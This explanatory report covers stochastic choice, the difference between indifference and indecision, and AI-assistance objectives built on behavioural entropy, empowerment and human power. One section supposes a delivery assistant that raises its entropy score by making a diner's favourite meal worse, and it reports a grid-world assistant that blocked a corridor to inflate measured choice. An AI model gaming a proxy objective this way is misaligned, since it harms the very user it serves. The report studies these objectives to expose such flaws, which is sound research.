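# Telling Indecision from an Abundance of Good Options in AI Assistance

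## What is the difference between having many good options and being unable to choose?

People often choose differently in situations that look the same, which economists call stochastic choice. Someone might order Thai food one Friday and Italian the next, even though the menus, the prices and their appetite haven't changed. A person who does this may have several good options and switch happily between them, or may be torn and decide differently each time.

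The difference matters for the design of AI assistants, which often do not know what their users want. One proposal is to help people anyway by widening their choices. *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques, 2021) proposed an artificial agent that learns to maximise the number of future states another agent can reach. Some assistants of this kind estimate how much choice a person has from how varied that person's behaviour is. Such an assistant could mistake someone who is unable to choose for someone who has many good options.

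### Four diners with the same record

Suppose four people each order dinner every Friday from either a Thai or an Italian restaurant. Over twenty Fridays, each person orders ten times from each restaurant.

Mara's tastes vary. On some Fridays she clearly wants noodles from the Thai restaurant, on others she clearly wants pasta from the Italian one, and she orders accordingly. Tom likes both restaurants equally and takes whichever comes to mind, which this report calls easy indifference. Ines goes back and forth for half an hour. The Thai food is healthier and the Italian food is more comforting, but she cannot decide how to weigh health against comfort, and she thinks about the rejected meal while eating the one she chose. She is experiencing decision conflict, which means feeling pulled between options that she cannot easily rank or bear to give up. Paul thinks both restaurants are poor.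 He orders because he has to eat, and he does not care which restaurant the food comes from.

A delivery app that stores only dates and restaurants could have the same twenty entries for all four people. But Mara and Tom have a pleasant evening, Ines has a decent meal after a bad half-hour, and Paul has a bad meal. They would also react very differently to a change in their options.

| Diner | If one restaurant closes | If a third, good restaurant opens | Help that would suit |
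|---|---|---|---|
| Mara | She loses out on about half her Fridays | She gains whenever it fits her mood | Keep both places available and learn what her cravings go with |
| Tom | He loses nothing | He gains only if it beats the other two | Pick for him, by price or delivery time |
| Ines | Her Fridays may get easier, but she loses something she valued | Her Fridays may get harder | Help her compare, or offer to decide |
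| Paul | He loses almost nothing | He gains more than anyone | Find him somewhere better to eat |

Picking for Tom saves him a minute. An assistant that picked for Mara without knowing her mood would be wrong about half the time.

### Utility, policy and entropy

Utility is a number that stands for how much a person prefers an option; the higher the number, the stronger the preference. In the older economic tradition only the order of the numbers matters. Models of stochastic choice also use the size of the gaps between them. In the standard version, which Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Choice Stochastic?*, set out, a person picks x over y whenever

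u(x) − u(y) + ε > 0

where u is utility and ε is a random error that differs from one occasion to the next. If the error pushes equally in both directions, an even split implies that u(x) − u(y) is zero. Now suppose that Tom values each restaurant at 8 and Paul values each at 2. Both differences are zero, so the model predicts the same behaviour from both men. Adding any constant to both utilities changes nothing, because it cancels in the subtraction. Choices in this model depend on relative value, meaning how much better the best option is than the rest. They carry no trace of overall value, meaning how good the options are on average, and overall value is exactly what Paul lacks.

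The same model, fitted to Mara's orders, would also return a difference of zero, even though she has a definite preference every Friday.

A policy is the set of probabilities with which an agent takes each available action in a given situation. Going by the record, all four diners have the same Friday policy: Thai with probability 0.5, Italian with probability 0.5. Behavioural variability is the degree to which a person chooses differently in situations that look the same, and entropy is one way to put a number on it. Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is. For options with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, its value in bits is

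H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

A diner who splits evenly between two restaurants has an entropy of 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 bit, the most that two options allow. One who orders Thai 99 times in 100 has an entropy of about 0.014 + 0.066, or 0.08 bits, and one who never varies has zero.

Ok and Tserenjigmid (2022), in *Indifference, indecisiveness, experimentation, and stochastic choice*, interpret these same two splits. Indifference is a natural reading of the even split, at least when the person always chooses either option over some third one. Indifference could also produce the 99-to-1 split, since an indifferent person need not choose both options equally often. But they find it more plausible in that case that the person strictly prefers the favourite and that the rare exceptions come from mistakes or changing moods. They warn that a record of choices can be compatible with indifference without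 establishing it.

Entropy also depends on what counts as the same situation. Suppose Mara wants noodles when the weather is cold. An app that recorded the temperature would show that she chose Thai every cold Friday and Italian every warm one, so her entropy within each kind of weather would be zero. Tom's entropy would stay at one bit with almost any extra detail the app could collect. A richer record can therefore, in principle, identify people whose tastes vary, as long as it includes what their tastes depend on.

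### Why the same person chooses differently

Easy indifference appears to be common. Gerasimou (2021), in *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, showed 138 participants fifty menus of gift-card bundles, each bundle worth £20, and let them select as many bundles per menu as they liked. One menu later counted for real, and anyone who had selected everything on it received one of its bundles at random, so selecting everything was safe only for someone who would be happy with any of them. 100 participants chose roughly as a consistent utility maximiser would, and 83% of those were indifferent between at least two of the bundles. However, the design assumes that people can compare the options, and a torn participant might also have selected everything to let the random draw decide.

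Ines's trouble resembles incomplete preferences, in which a person neither ranks some pairs of options nor judges them equally good. Ok and Tserenjigmid attribute such gaps to missing information about the options, uncertainty about one's own tastes, or options that differ in several respects at once. But a person can have incomplete preferences without feeling stuck. For example, someone may be unable to compare two holidays and still book one easily.

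Paul's choices vary for the same reason as Tom's. He is just as indifferent between his options, though they are worse. Why a person's choices vary is therefore a separate question from how good the options are.

Three further sources remain: exploration, error and deliberate randomising.

Exploration means trying an option to find out how good it is. In *Resolving Feynman's restaurant problem reveals optimal solutions and human strategies*, Christian, Russek and Griffiths (2026) reconstructed a puzzle that Richard Feynman worked out in the 1970s. A diner has a fixed number of nights in a city and must decide each night whether to try a new restaurant or return to the best one so far. If every quality between 0 and 1 is equally likely, the best policy is to try new places until one scores above √n / (√n + 1), where n is the number of nights left, and then stay with it. The threshold is 0.75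 with nine nights left and 0.5 on the last night. The 2,520 participants in their experiment also lowered their standards at a roughly constant rate as the nights ran out, though they explored more in the first few nights than that rate would predict.

Someone who is exploring varies her choices at first and then settles. Exploration is therefore a good explanation for somebody's first month in a new city, but a poor one for twenty Fridays split evenly between two familiar restaurants. Ok and Tserenjigmid's definition of experimentation supports this. Under their definition, a person who experiments still picks her favourites most often, so an even split between two options means that she ranks them equally.

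Error is picking the option one likes less because of haste, misreading or noise in how one weighs the two. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues found that people choose less consistently the closer two options are in utility, as the formula above predicts. These errors are therefore most common when the person loses least by making them.

Some people also vary their answers on purpose. *Revealed Preferences for Randomization* (Agranov and Ortoleva, 2022) reviews experiments in which participants answered the same question several times in a row and were told it would repeat. In one experiment, 71% of participants still gave different answers, almost exclusively on "hard" questions where neither option was clearly better. When the experimenters asked why, most answers amounted to not being sure what to choose, which sounds more like Ines than Tom.

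Researchers dispute how much everyday inconsistency this explains. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues reanalysed the same study and pointed out that its hard questions all involved very small differences in utility and its easy ones large differences, with nothing in between. With that design, ordinary noise near indifference would produce the same pattern. Their reanalysis concerns repetitions spaced apart, so it doesn't challenge the 71% figure, and they accept that some people like to randomise when offered the means, though they doubt that it happens often. In their own third experiment, participants paid for a coin flip only 4.5% of the time, and 165 of 221 never did. About a quarter did so at least once, close to the 29% in the earlier study. The two teams seem to disagree less about how many people will ever pay for a coin flip than about whether randomising explains inconsistent choices in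 general.

### Signs beyond the choice itself

Response time is the time from seeing the options to choosing one. Konovalov and Krajbich (2019) observe in *Revealed strength of preference* that a single choice does not show how strong the preference behind it was, whereas response times are easy to record and often get shorter as preference gets stronger. The drift-diffusion model, in which noisy evidence builds up until it triggers a choice, predicts this pattern. Under this model, Mara would choose quickly and Ines slowly. Tom doesn't fit the pattern, because he has no preference and still orders in seconds.

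Even a clear difference in response time can have a trivial cause. When Gerasimou's participants faced two bundles, they took 5.8 seconds on average if they selected one and 7.6 seconds if they selected both. Having a clear favourite may have made the decision easier, but Gerasimou notes that ticking two boxes also takes longer than ticking one.

Deferral means putting off or avoiding a choice when that is allowed. *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (2022) tests a model of a person who chooses when one option is clearly best and defers when she cannot compare the options. If Ines were not hungry, she might well close the app without ordering. Paul might do the same, but because neither restaurant is good enough. A skipped Friday would be a hint that the diner is not Mara or Tom, but it would not show whether the diner needs help with deciding or a better restaurant.

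### Three senses of welfare

Agranov and Ortoleva remark that conclusions about welfare vary greatly depending on how one interprets stochastic choice. They also depend on what "welfare" means. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*, philosophers usually sort theories of well-being by whether they identify it with pleasure, satisfied desire, or a list of goods that may include autonomy. Each theory has a rough counterpart in choosing dinner.

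Welfare can mean getting what one prefers. Economists came to favour this sense partly because pleasure and pain are hard to measure, while choices can be observed and seem to reveal desires. Mara and Tom do well by this standard. Paul gets the best the two restaurants can offer him, though neither offers him much. We may be unable to judge Ines's welfare by this standard, because if she can neither rank the two meals nor call them equal, she has no preferred meal to get or miss.

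Welfare can also mean feeling well while choosing, and here Ines does badly however good her dinner turns out to be.

Having many good options can also mean having freedom to choose. By a simple count, all four diners are equally free because each has two restaurants. Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, uses a more demanding idea, opportunity freedom, which is the extent to which a set of options offers a person real opportunities to achieve. Paul has less opportunity freedom than the others. Sen (1987), in *Freedom of Choice*, separates the intrinsic value of freedom from its instrumental role, a distinction that matters for Ines. If freedom is valuable only as a means to good evenings, she might simply gain from one restaurant closing, but if it is also valuable in itself, she loses something even though her Fridays become calmer.

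If an assistant removed the Italian restaurant from Ines's screen without telling her, it would be trading one of these kinds of welfare for another on her behalf. Even a correct theory of what is good for her would not by itself justify that. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, a theory of well-being has no direct moral implications, and someone may hold a demanding view of what is good for people and still reject all paternalistic interference.

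The assistant can observe orders, response times, skipped Fridays and whatever the diners tell it. Which of these signs distinguish Mara and Tom from Ines and Paul, and how far should an assistant rely on them? A wrong guess could give Ines more to agonise over or deprive Mara of the meal she wanted.

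## Why would an AI assistant read varied behaviour as a sign of many options?

Franzmeyer and colleagues start from the idea that an assistant can help people without knowing their goals, for example by holding a door open. People often cannot state their goals in full, and some of their goals conflict, so an assistant that pursues a stated goal may pursue the wrong one. But being able to reach many future situations helps with almost any goal.

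Franzmeyer and colleagues support this with a theorem by Alexander Turner and others about agents that choose optimally. Suppose one action leads to a single outcome, and another leads to a choice between two different outcomes. If we have no reason to expect any of the three to be better than the others, there is a two-in-three chance that the best one is available through the second action. The theorem extends this to larger sets of outcomes. It shows that for most possible goals, it is better to take the action that keeps more options open, provided the smaller set of outcomes resembles part of the larger one. Since this holds for most goals but not necessarily all, it is not guaranteed to hold for any particular person.

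### From counting options to measuring behaviour

To act on this idea, an assistant must measure how much choice a person has. Franzmeyer and colleagues propose three measures, each easier to compute than the one before. They call the agent receiving help the leader.

Discrete choice is the number of situations, or states, that the leader has some chance of being in after n steps:

DC = number of states s with P(s after n steps) > 0

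This is hard to compute in a large world, and it treats a state that the leader almost never reaches like one it reaches daily. Entropic choice uses the entropy of the same distribution instead:

EC = −Σ P(s after n steps) log P(s after n steps)

Immediate choice looks only one step ahead. It assumes that each action leads to a different state and that the world adds no randomness of its own. Under those assumptions the entropy of the next state equals the entropy of the leader's policy π:

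IC = −Σ π(a) log π(a)

At this point the assistant is measuring how varied the leader's behaviour is. It can learn π by watching the leader, without knowing their goals.

The inference from varied behaviour to many options is partly sound. Entropy cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of possible outcomes, so a diner whose orders have an entropy of one bit must have at least two options, and Ines does have two restaurants to choose from. But entropy does not measure how good those options are. Nor does low entropy mean that there are few options, since someone who orders Thai every Friday has an entropy of zero whether the app lists one restaurant or fifty.

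Discrete choice has a milder version of the second problem. The probabilities in all three formulas come from what the leader actually does, so a restaurant a diner never orders from does not count as an option.

### How the method performed

Franzmeyer and colleagues first tested the method in small grid worlds. In one, the leader could reach an apple only if the assistant stood on a switch that held a door open. In another, the apple lay at the end of a narrow corridor, and the assistant only had to stay out of the way. The assistant's behaviour depended on how many steps ahead it estimated how much choice the leader would have, and on how much weight it gave to later choice. With a long horizon and a high weight on the future, the assistant opened the door and left the corridor free. With a short horizon, it left the door shut when the weight was low and blocked the corridor when the weight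 was high. Blocking the corridor raised the leader's estimated choice, because the leader has few available moves inside a corridor, but it also kept the leader from the apple.

Larger tests used immediate choice. In a foraging game, two agents had to stand beside an apple at the same time to collect it. A leader with a cooperative partner had 55.3% of the maximum immediate choice and earned 94.3% of the maximum reward. With a partner that moved at random, those figures fell to 19.1% and 4.0%. The researchers then trained a new partner using only the leader's immediate choice as its reward, and it learned to help about as well as a partner that shared the leader's reward.

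In a game of tag, three assistants trained in this way protected a leader from its pursuers better than assistants that shared the leader's reward. Franzmeyer and colleagues suspect this is because immediate choice gives feedback at every step, while the shared reward comes mostly when a pursuer catches the leader.

In another experiment, which involved no movement, an assistant handed out three types of resource to two consumers. Consumers failed to get what they tried to consume 34% of the time when the assistant distributed resources at random, 8% when it knew their preferences, and 7% to 8% when it maximised their choice.

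These results show that behavioural variability can be a good proxy for success when being stuck means having few moves. But the leaders were all artificial agents that could not be undecided. In the resource game, each consumer liked two of the three resources and picked between those two at random, so variety in its choices always meant that it had two acceptable options. An assistant cannot assume that variety in Ines's choices means the same thing.

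*Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy action-state path space* (2022) describes a similar objective in a simulated agent with a pet. When the agent gave equal weight to the variety of its own actions and the variety of places it and its pet could occupy, it left the pet's fence open almost all the time. When it valued only the variety of its own actions, the fence was open about half the time. A pet pacing in distress would also score well on variety of location, so leaving the fence open does not necessarily show concern for its welfare.

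### When is variety worth something?

Franzmeyer and colleagues assume that the leader picks better actions more often. The usual formula for this is softmax choice, which economists call the logit model. It gives option i the probability

pᵢ = exp(uᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ / τ)

where u is utility and τ is a noise parameter. Suppose someone values Thai at 8 and Italian at 7. With τ at 0.1, they almost always order Thai. With τ at 1, they order it 73% of the time, and with τ at 10, 52% of the time.

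Softmax choice has a property that explains why entropy can look like a benefit. Set τ to 1 and write L for ln Σⱼ exp(uⱼ), a quantity known as the log-sum-exp of the utilities. Taking the logarithm of the softmax formula gives

ln pᵢ = uᵢ − L

Multiplying both sides by pᵢ and adding up over all the options gives

Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ = Σ pᵢuᵢ − L

The left-hand side is minus the entropy H, so

L = Σ pᵢuᵢ + H

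Log-sum-exp equals expected utility plus entropy. The entropy uses natural logarithms, so one bit equals 0.693 nats. For other values of τ, the entropy term becomes τH and L becomes τ ln Σⱼ exp(uⱼ / τ).

This is only algebra, and it holds for anyone whose choices follow the formula. Whether L also measures how well off the person is depends on where the randomness comes from. *The role of entropy in the logit model* (Galichon, 2026) describes a case in which it does. Each option is worth uᵢ + εᵢ, where εᵢ is a taste that the chooser knows but the researcher cannot observe, and everyone picks the option with the highest total. If these tastes are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution with mean zero, then choices follow softmax and the average value of the chosen option is exactly L. Galichon describes a population of consumers, but the same mathematics applies to one person whose tastes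 change independently from one occasion to the next. The sequel, *Beyond the logit model* (2026), shows that other distributions of tastes lead to other forms of entropy.

Mara, whose tastes vary, fits this case. If she values each restaurant at 8 on average, having both is worth 8.693 to her, because she can order from whichever suits her that evening. The extra 0.693 is the entropy term, and it is a real benefit. Tom has no cravings that a second restaurant would satisfy, so his dinners are worth 8 with or without it.

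When people's choices vary because they make mistakes, an extra option can leave them worse off. Suppose two people both value Thai at 8 and Italian at 7 on average, and both order Thai 73% of the time. The first has varying tastes, so her dinners are worth 8.31 on average. The second always prefers Thai by one unit but sometimes orders Italian by mistake, so his dinners are worth 7.73 on average. If the Italian restaurant closed, the first person would lose 0.31 per dinner and the second would gain 0.27.

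For Ines, we would at least have to subtract something for the bad half-hour. People can feel anxious even when all their options are good, and the entropy term does not account for that. It may also be a mistake to assign utilities to her two meals if she cannot compare them.

### Entropy as a measure of freedom

Economists and philosophers have long tried to measure freedom of choice. In 1990, Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu showed that anyone who accepts three simple conditions must rank menus by the number of options they contain. One condition is that all menus with a single option offer the same freedom. The philosopher Patrick Suppes later proposed using entropy instead of a count.

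Erlander's *Welfare, Benefit and Freedom of Choice* (2010), on transport planning, treats the entropy of observed choices as "revealed freedom of choice" and subtracts expected cost from it to measure welfare. This measure has the same form as the log-sum-exp identity, with costs in place of utilities. Rommeswinkel (2021) derives Rényi entropy, a family that includes ordinary entropy, from a set of axioms as an index of consumer freedom, and applies the index to US data from 2004 to 2017.

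Amartya Sen objected to measuring freedom by counting options because their quality matters too. Three terrible options do not give someone as much freedom as three excellent ones. The objection also applies to entropy, which is the same for Paul as for Tom. It applies only in part to Erlander's welfare measure, because that measure also includes cost. It still applies to immediate choice, which keeps the entropy but drops the expected utility.

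### How an assistant could gain by spoiling the best option

Dropping expected utility can do more harm than failing to notice that Paul's options are bad. The table below shows softmax choices between two restaurants, with τ = 1.

| Utilities | Chance of choosing the first | Entropy | Expected utility | Log-sum-exp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 50% | 0.693 | 5 | 5.69 |
| −5 and −5 | 50% | 0.693 | −5 | −4.31 |
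| 10 and 5 | 99.3% | 0.04 | 9.97 | 10.01 |

The diner in the last row is much better off than the other two but has the lowest entropy, because one restaurant is clearly better than the other. Suppose a delivery app maximises this diner's immediate choice. It could reduce the value of a Thai dinner from 10 to 5 by delaying every Thai delivery until the food arrives cold. The diner would then split orders evenly, and entropy would rise from 0.04 to 0.693. This would be a large improvement by the app's objective, even though the diner's average dinner would lose half its value.

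The app could produce the same entropy by improving the Italian food from 5 to 10. But its objective doesn't favour that, and it is usually easier to ruin a good meal than to make a mediocre one twice as good.

An app that maximised log-sum-exp (L) would have no reason to do this. Galichon notes that when an option's utility rises slightly, L rises by that amount multiplied by the probability of choosing the option. Under softmax that probability is always positive, so spoiling any option lowers L. In this example, L would fall from 10.01 to 5.69. But computing L requires knowing the utilities, and the assistant used entropy because it did not know them.

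Discrete choice doesn't reward spoiling the food in this example either, since the diner has two possible dinners before and after, but it also doesn't reward improving the food.

Franzmeyer and colleagues came closest to this failure in their corridor experiment, where the assistant also raised the leader's measured choice by cutting the leader off from what it wanted most. A longer horizon fixed the problem in that grid because the assistant could then account for what lay further along. It would not help with the dinner decision, which takes only one step.

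### Measuring what a person could do

One response is to measure what a person could do instead of what they actually do. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed such a measure in 2005 and called it empowerment. It is the greatest amount of information that a person's actions could carry about what happens next:

E = max over p(a) of I(A; S′)

Here A is the action, S′ is the resulting state, and I is mutual information, which measures how much we learn about one by knowing the other. The maximum is over every possible policy, or way of acting. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) explain in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* that the policy that achieves the maximum is used to score the situation and does not describe what the person will do.

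With two restaurants that reliably deliver different meals, all four diners have an empowerment of one bit, and so does a person who orders Thai every week. An assistant that maximises empowerment therefore would not raise its score by making someone waver or by delivering cold noodles.

However, empowerment can count influence that nobody wants. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues construct a world in which a robot can offer a person one of two interfaces for three steps. The first lets the person achieve any of four goals. The second is a board of seven switches that have nothing to do with those goals. The person can flip one of the seven switches or none at each step, so the board allows 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 histories, or 9 bits of empowerment. The first interface allows 13 histories, or about 3.7 bits, because the person can reach one of four goals at one of three times, or reach none. A robot that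 maximises empowerment would therefore offer the switches.

Empowerment is also hard to compute because of the maximum, so many recent systems use a simpler quantity. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) calls it effective empowerment and computes it from the policy that a person actually follows. This brings back the original problem, because if every action leads reliably to its own outcome, the mutual information between actions and outcomes equals the entropy of the actions. Ines then has one bit of effective empowerment, and the person who always orders Thai has none.

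Ruiz-Serra and colleagues split this kind of influence into what the outcome reveals about the person's goal and "goal-blind influence", which comes from exploration, noise or deliberate mixing. If we treat Mara's craving as her goal for the evening, her one bit is all of the first kind, since her order reveals her craving. Tom's goal is the same every Friday, so his one bit is all goal-blind. So is Ines's, if she is trying to satisfy the same mixture of aims each week. The split separates Mara from Tom and Ines but not Tom from Ines, and an assistant could make it only if it knew something about their goals.

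None of this shows that inferring goals is safer overall. Yang and colleagues placed an assistant, its user and a bystander in randomly generated grid worlds and measured whether the assistant reduced the bystander's influence, compared with an assistant that acted at random. An assistant that maximised the user's effective empowerment did so in 27% to 56% of layouts, depending on its abilities, while one that inferred the user's goal did so in 49% to 96%. The gap was largest when the assistant could freeze the bystander in place.

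### Leaving unpredictable decisions to the person

Another approach is to use unpredictability as a sign that the assistant should stop. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, did this with a coding assistant. Their method, Empower, takes a program that someone has already written and cuts it off at a random point. A language model then estimates how predictable the rest of the program is. Empower finds the longest continuation that satisfies

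−log₂ P(continuation | program so far) < η

and trains the assistant to suggest exactly that much. With the threshold η at 4, the setting in their user study, the assistant learns to continue for as long as the model gives the whole continuation a probability above 1 in 16. The idea is that the assistant writes the obvious code and hands over when a real decision comes up.

The method relies on the fact that the effective empowerment of a person's next piece of text cannot exceed the entropy of that text. Predictable text therefore has little influence, and the person loses little by letting the assistant write it. But unpredictable text may have little influence too. For example, a programmer might choose variable names unpredictably without affecting what the program does.

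Eighteen people tried the Empower assistant and an untrained version of the same model that suggested at most 20 tokens (short pieces of text) at a time. Of these people, 78% said they would enjoy using Empower more. They accepted 8.1% of its suggestions, compared with 6.2% for the other assistant, and deleted less of the text they had accepted. Empower also made fewer suggestions, and they were about half as long, so people may have liked being interrupted less. In tests where another language model played the programmer, Empower led to more correct programs than several assistants with short or fixed-length suggestions, which suggests that brevity isn't the whole explanation. All the tasks were competitive programming problems, which differ from most everyday coding.

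Empower uses variability more cautiously than immediate choice does. If it misjudges a decision, the assistant usually just stops too early, and the programmer types a line that the assistant could have written. This can easily happen because the model that estimated predictability was not given the problem the programmer was solving, so a line it rated unpredictable might have been obvious to the programmer.

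The method would serve Ines less well. An assistant designed this way would handle her address and payment details but leave her to choose alone between Thai and Italian, the only part she finds difficult.

### Adding a model of the person

The most recent proposals try to measure whether people can get what they want. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, define a person's power as

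power = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ

where the sum runs over many goals g that the person might have. C(g) is the probability that the person would achieve g if they pursued it, with a discount for delay. ζ is a number above 1 that makes reliable success count for more, and Heitzig and Potham suggest setting it to 2. The assistant doesn't need to know which goal someone has. But it does need a model of how the person behaves when pursuing each goal, including the mistakes they make.

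On this measure, random behaviour lowers a person's power. Suppose there are two possible goals, a Thai dinner and an Italian one. Somebody who always gets the dinner she wants has a C of 1 for each goal, so her power is log₂ 2, or one bit. Somebody who orders at random, whatever she wants, has a C of 0.5 for each. The squares add up to 0.5, so her power is log₂ 0.5, or minus one bit. Immediate choice would give this second person its highest possible score.

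The same reasoning limits how many options an assistant should offer. Heitzig and Potham model a person who chooses by softmax, with the option that achieves their goal worth 1 and all others worth 0. They write β for 1/τ, so a higher β means a more accurate chooser. The best number of options is then about

(e^β − 1) / (ζ − 1)

For β and ζ both equal to 2, this is about six. With two options, the person picks the right one 88% of the time, and their power is 0.63 bits. With six, accuracy falls to 60% but power rises to 1.09 bits. With twenty, accuracy falls to 28% and power drops to 0.65 bits, barely more than with two. Under the same approach, an assistant sometimes asks for confirmation before acting. In an example where people make mistakes 10% of the time, it asks once.

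In an earlier paper, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), Heitzig and Potham tested a similar measure in a small grid world. In all five training runs, a robot learned to fetch a key, unlock a door and step aside so a person could pass. They also let people's accuracy vary with the situation, which gives an assistant a reason to steer people towards choices they handle well. That could benefit Ines if the model reflected her difficulty with this choice.

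Even so, the measure has no term for how it feels to choose. If Ines always ended up with a dinner that matched her goal, her power would be as high as Mara's, no matter how long she agonised. And since every goal counts equally, Paul's two bad dinners are worth as much as Tom's two good ones. As a compromise, Heitzig and Potham suggest that the assistant gradually learn which goals a person is likely to have and give those more weight. That would help Paul if the app listed a better restaurant and learned that he wanted to eat there.

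The result also depends heavily on the model of behaviour. Heitzig and Potham warn that a convenient but inaccurate model could lead an assistant into "wishful thinking" about how much power people have.

### Assistants that infer rewards

An assistant that learns what people want from their choices would at least try to raise their utility, so it would have no obvious reason to deliver cold noodles. But it faces a related ambiguity. Under softmax choice,

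ln(p₁ / p₂) = (u₁ − u₂) / τ

so a choice between two options reveals only the ratio of the utility difference to the noise. Somebody who orders Thai 73% of the time may prefer it by 1 unit with τ at 1, or by 10 units with τ at 10.

An even split can therefore mean that two options are about equally good, or that the person chooses very noisily. Suppose one diner values both restaurants equally, while another prefers Thai by 2 units but has a τ of 10, and so orders Thai 55% of the time. Over twenty Fridays, the chance of exactly ten orders from each restaurant is 18% for the first diner and 16% for the second, so a record like Tom's hardly distinguishes them. Yet an assistant could safely pick the cheaper meal for the first diner, while the second would be better off with Thai.

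An assistant could try to estimate τ from the person's other choices. This works only if the person is equally noisy across choices, and someone may well be decisive about films but indecisive about dinner. In their 2025 paper, Heitzig and Potham avoid inferring people's actual goals partly because preferences change and may not be identifiable from observed behaviour.

Both explanations of an even split may be wrong for Ines. Formal tests for indecisiveness compare choices across several menus, but her record covers only one. An assistant that relied on a softmax model would treat her like Tom and order the cheaper dinner.

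## Can a record of choices alone separate indifference from indecision?

Tom's and Ines's records will look alike as long as they have only the same two options. But suppose the Italian restaurant starts adding a free dessert. Tom liked both places equally, so he now has a reason to order Italian every time. Ines might keep choosing as before, because a dessert doesn't settle how she should weigh health against comfort. A record of choices can therefore sometimes separate indifference from indecision, but only if it covers more than one set of options.

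### Why economists assumed that choices reveal a complete ranking

Economists have often assumed that preferences are complete, with no gaps like the one between Ines's two dinners. This assumption makes it easy to infer preferences from choices. As Danan explains in *Towards a Positive Economic Theory of Indecisiveness*, someone with complete preferences finds x at least as good as y exactly when she chooses x over y, apart from the usual difficulty of detecting indifference.

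We can infer less from a choice if we don't assume that preferences are complete. Ines has to eat, so she orders something even when she can't compare the meals. An economist who assumes completeness would read one order as a preference and a mixture of orders as indifference, and would count nothing she did at dinner as indecision. Eliaz and Ok (2006), in *Indifference or indecisiveness?*, say that economists commonly believe the preferences people reveal by choosing must be complete. They argue against this belief by weakening the usual test of consistency.

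The usual test is the weak axiom of revealed preference. To apply it, we need to know every option a person is willing to pick from each menu. If she has ever picked x when y was available, the axiom treats x as at least as good as y. So whenever both are on a menu and she is willing to pick y, she must be willing to pick x too.

Eliaz and Ok's axiom is weaker. It requires her to accept x only if, for each option she is willing to pick from the current menu, she has at some point picked x when that option was available. The usual axiom requires her to accept x if this is true of even one such option.

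The table shows how this works for Tom and Ines, assuming that both of them like dessert.

| Menu | Tom picks | Ines picks |
|---|---|---|
| Thai, plain Italian | Either | Either |
| Plain Italian, Italian with dessert | Italian with dessert | Italian with dessert |
| Thai, Italian with dessert | Italian with dessert | Either |
| All three | Italian with dessert | Thai or Italian with dessert |

Tom satisfies both axioms, but Ines breaks the usual one. She sometimes orders plain Italian when Thai is available, and she is willing to order Thai from the full menu, so under that axiom she should also be willing to order plain Italian from the full menu. She never does, because the full menu also offers the same meal with a dessert. Eliaz and Ok's axiom allows this, since she has never picked plain Italian when the meal with dessert was available.

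Someone who satisfies the weaker axiom behaves as if she picks any option that nothing else on the menu beats. Eliaz and Ok treat two such options as equally good only if they compare in the same way with every third option. For Ines, Italian with dessert beats plain Italian but not Thai, so she is unable to rank Thai and plain Italian rather than indifferent between them. Philosophers call this reasoning the small-improvement argument.

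If the app mistakes Ines for Tom, she could lose her dessert. Suppose she is about to get the Italian meal with dessert, and the app offers to swap it for Thai. She has no preference between them, so she might agree. The app then offers to swap the Thai meal for plain Italian, and she might agree again. She would end up with a worse version of the meal she started with. Tom would refuse the first swap. *Indecisiveness, Undesirability and Overload Revealed Through Rational Choice Deferral* (Gerasimou, 2016) describes a test by Michael Mandler that uses such sequences. If a person swaps between options she does not rank and ends up with something clearly better or worse than she had at first, she must have been indecisive at some point. An assistant that took Ines to be indifferent could accidentally leave her with a worse meal by repeatedly substituting a cheaper one that she seemed to like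 just as much.

### The same test with choice frequencies

A delivery app records how often people pick each meal and has no list of the meals they would accept. Ok and Tserenjigmid therefore state the distinction in terms of probabilities. Write P(x, S) for the probability that a person chooses x from menu S. Her choices are "induced by indifference" if some complete and transitive ranking satisfies

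P(x, S) > 0 exactly when x is at least as good as every option in S

They are "induced by lack of strict preference" if some ranking, which may have gaps, satisfies

P(x, S) > 0 exactly when no option in S is strictly better than x

The second definition also uses Eliaz and Ok's condition on which options count as equally good. If the ranking has no gaps, the two definitions give the same result.

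Ines's record matches an example that Ok and Tserenjigmid use to illustrate the difference. She chooses Thai half the time against Italian with dessert and half the time against plain Italian, but she always chooses Italian with dessert over plain Italian. From all three, she picks Thai half the time and Italian with dessert half the time. If she were choosing out of indifference, Thai would be exactly as good as each of the Italian meals. By transitivity, the two Italian meals would then be equally good, but she always takes the dessert. No complete ranking fits her choices, but a ranking that leaves Thai unranked against both Italian meals fits all four menus.

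An app could collect this kind of evidence whenever a restaurant runs a small promotion. If Ines is still equally likely to order Thai or Italian on dessert nights, she has a 1 in 32 chance of ordering Italian on five of them in a row. Five out of five would be fairly good evidence that a diner resembles Tom. A single Thai order on a dessert night would contradict exact indifference, unless it was a mistake.

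The two definitions also support different conclusions about welfare. If Tom's choices come from indifference, Thai and plain Italian are equally good for him, and an assistant can pick either. If Ines's choices come from a lack of strict preference, we learn that dessert improves her Italian meal but not whether Thai would be better for her. Ok and Tserenjigmid warn that each ranking is a guide to welfare only if the person chooses for the assumed reason.

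### Who else would pass or fail

Ok and Tserenjigmid call their conditions necessary but not sufficient. Someone who fails the indifference test cannot be choosing out of indifference alone, but passing proves little, because the test checks only whether each probability is above zero. Anyone who sometimes picks every option from every menu passes trivially, including anyone who follows the softmax rule. Ines would also pass if she occasionally tapped the wrong button and ordered plain Italian when the dessert was available, and her record would then fit indifference among all three meals.

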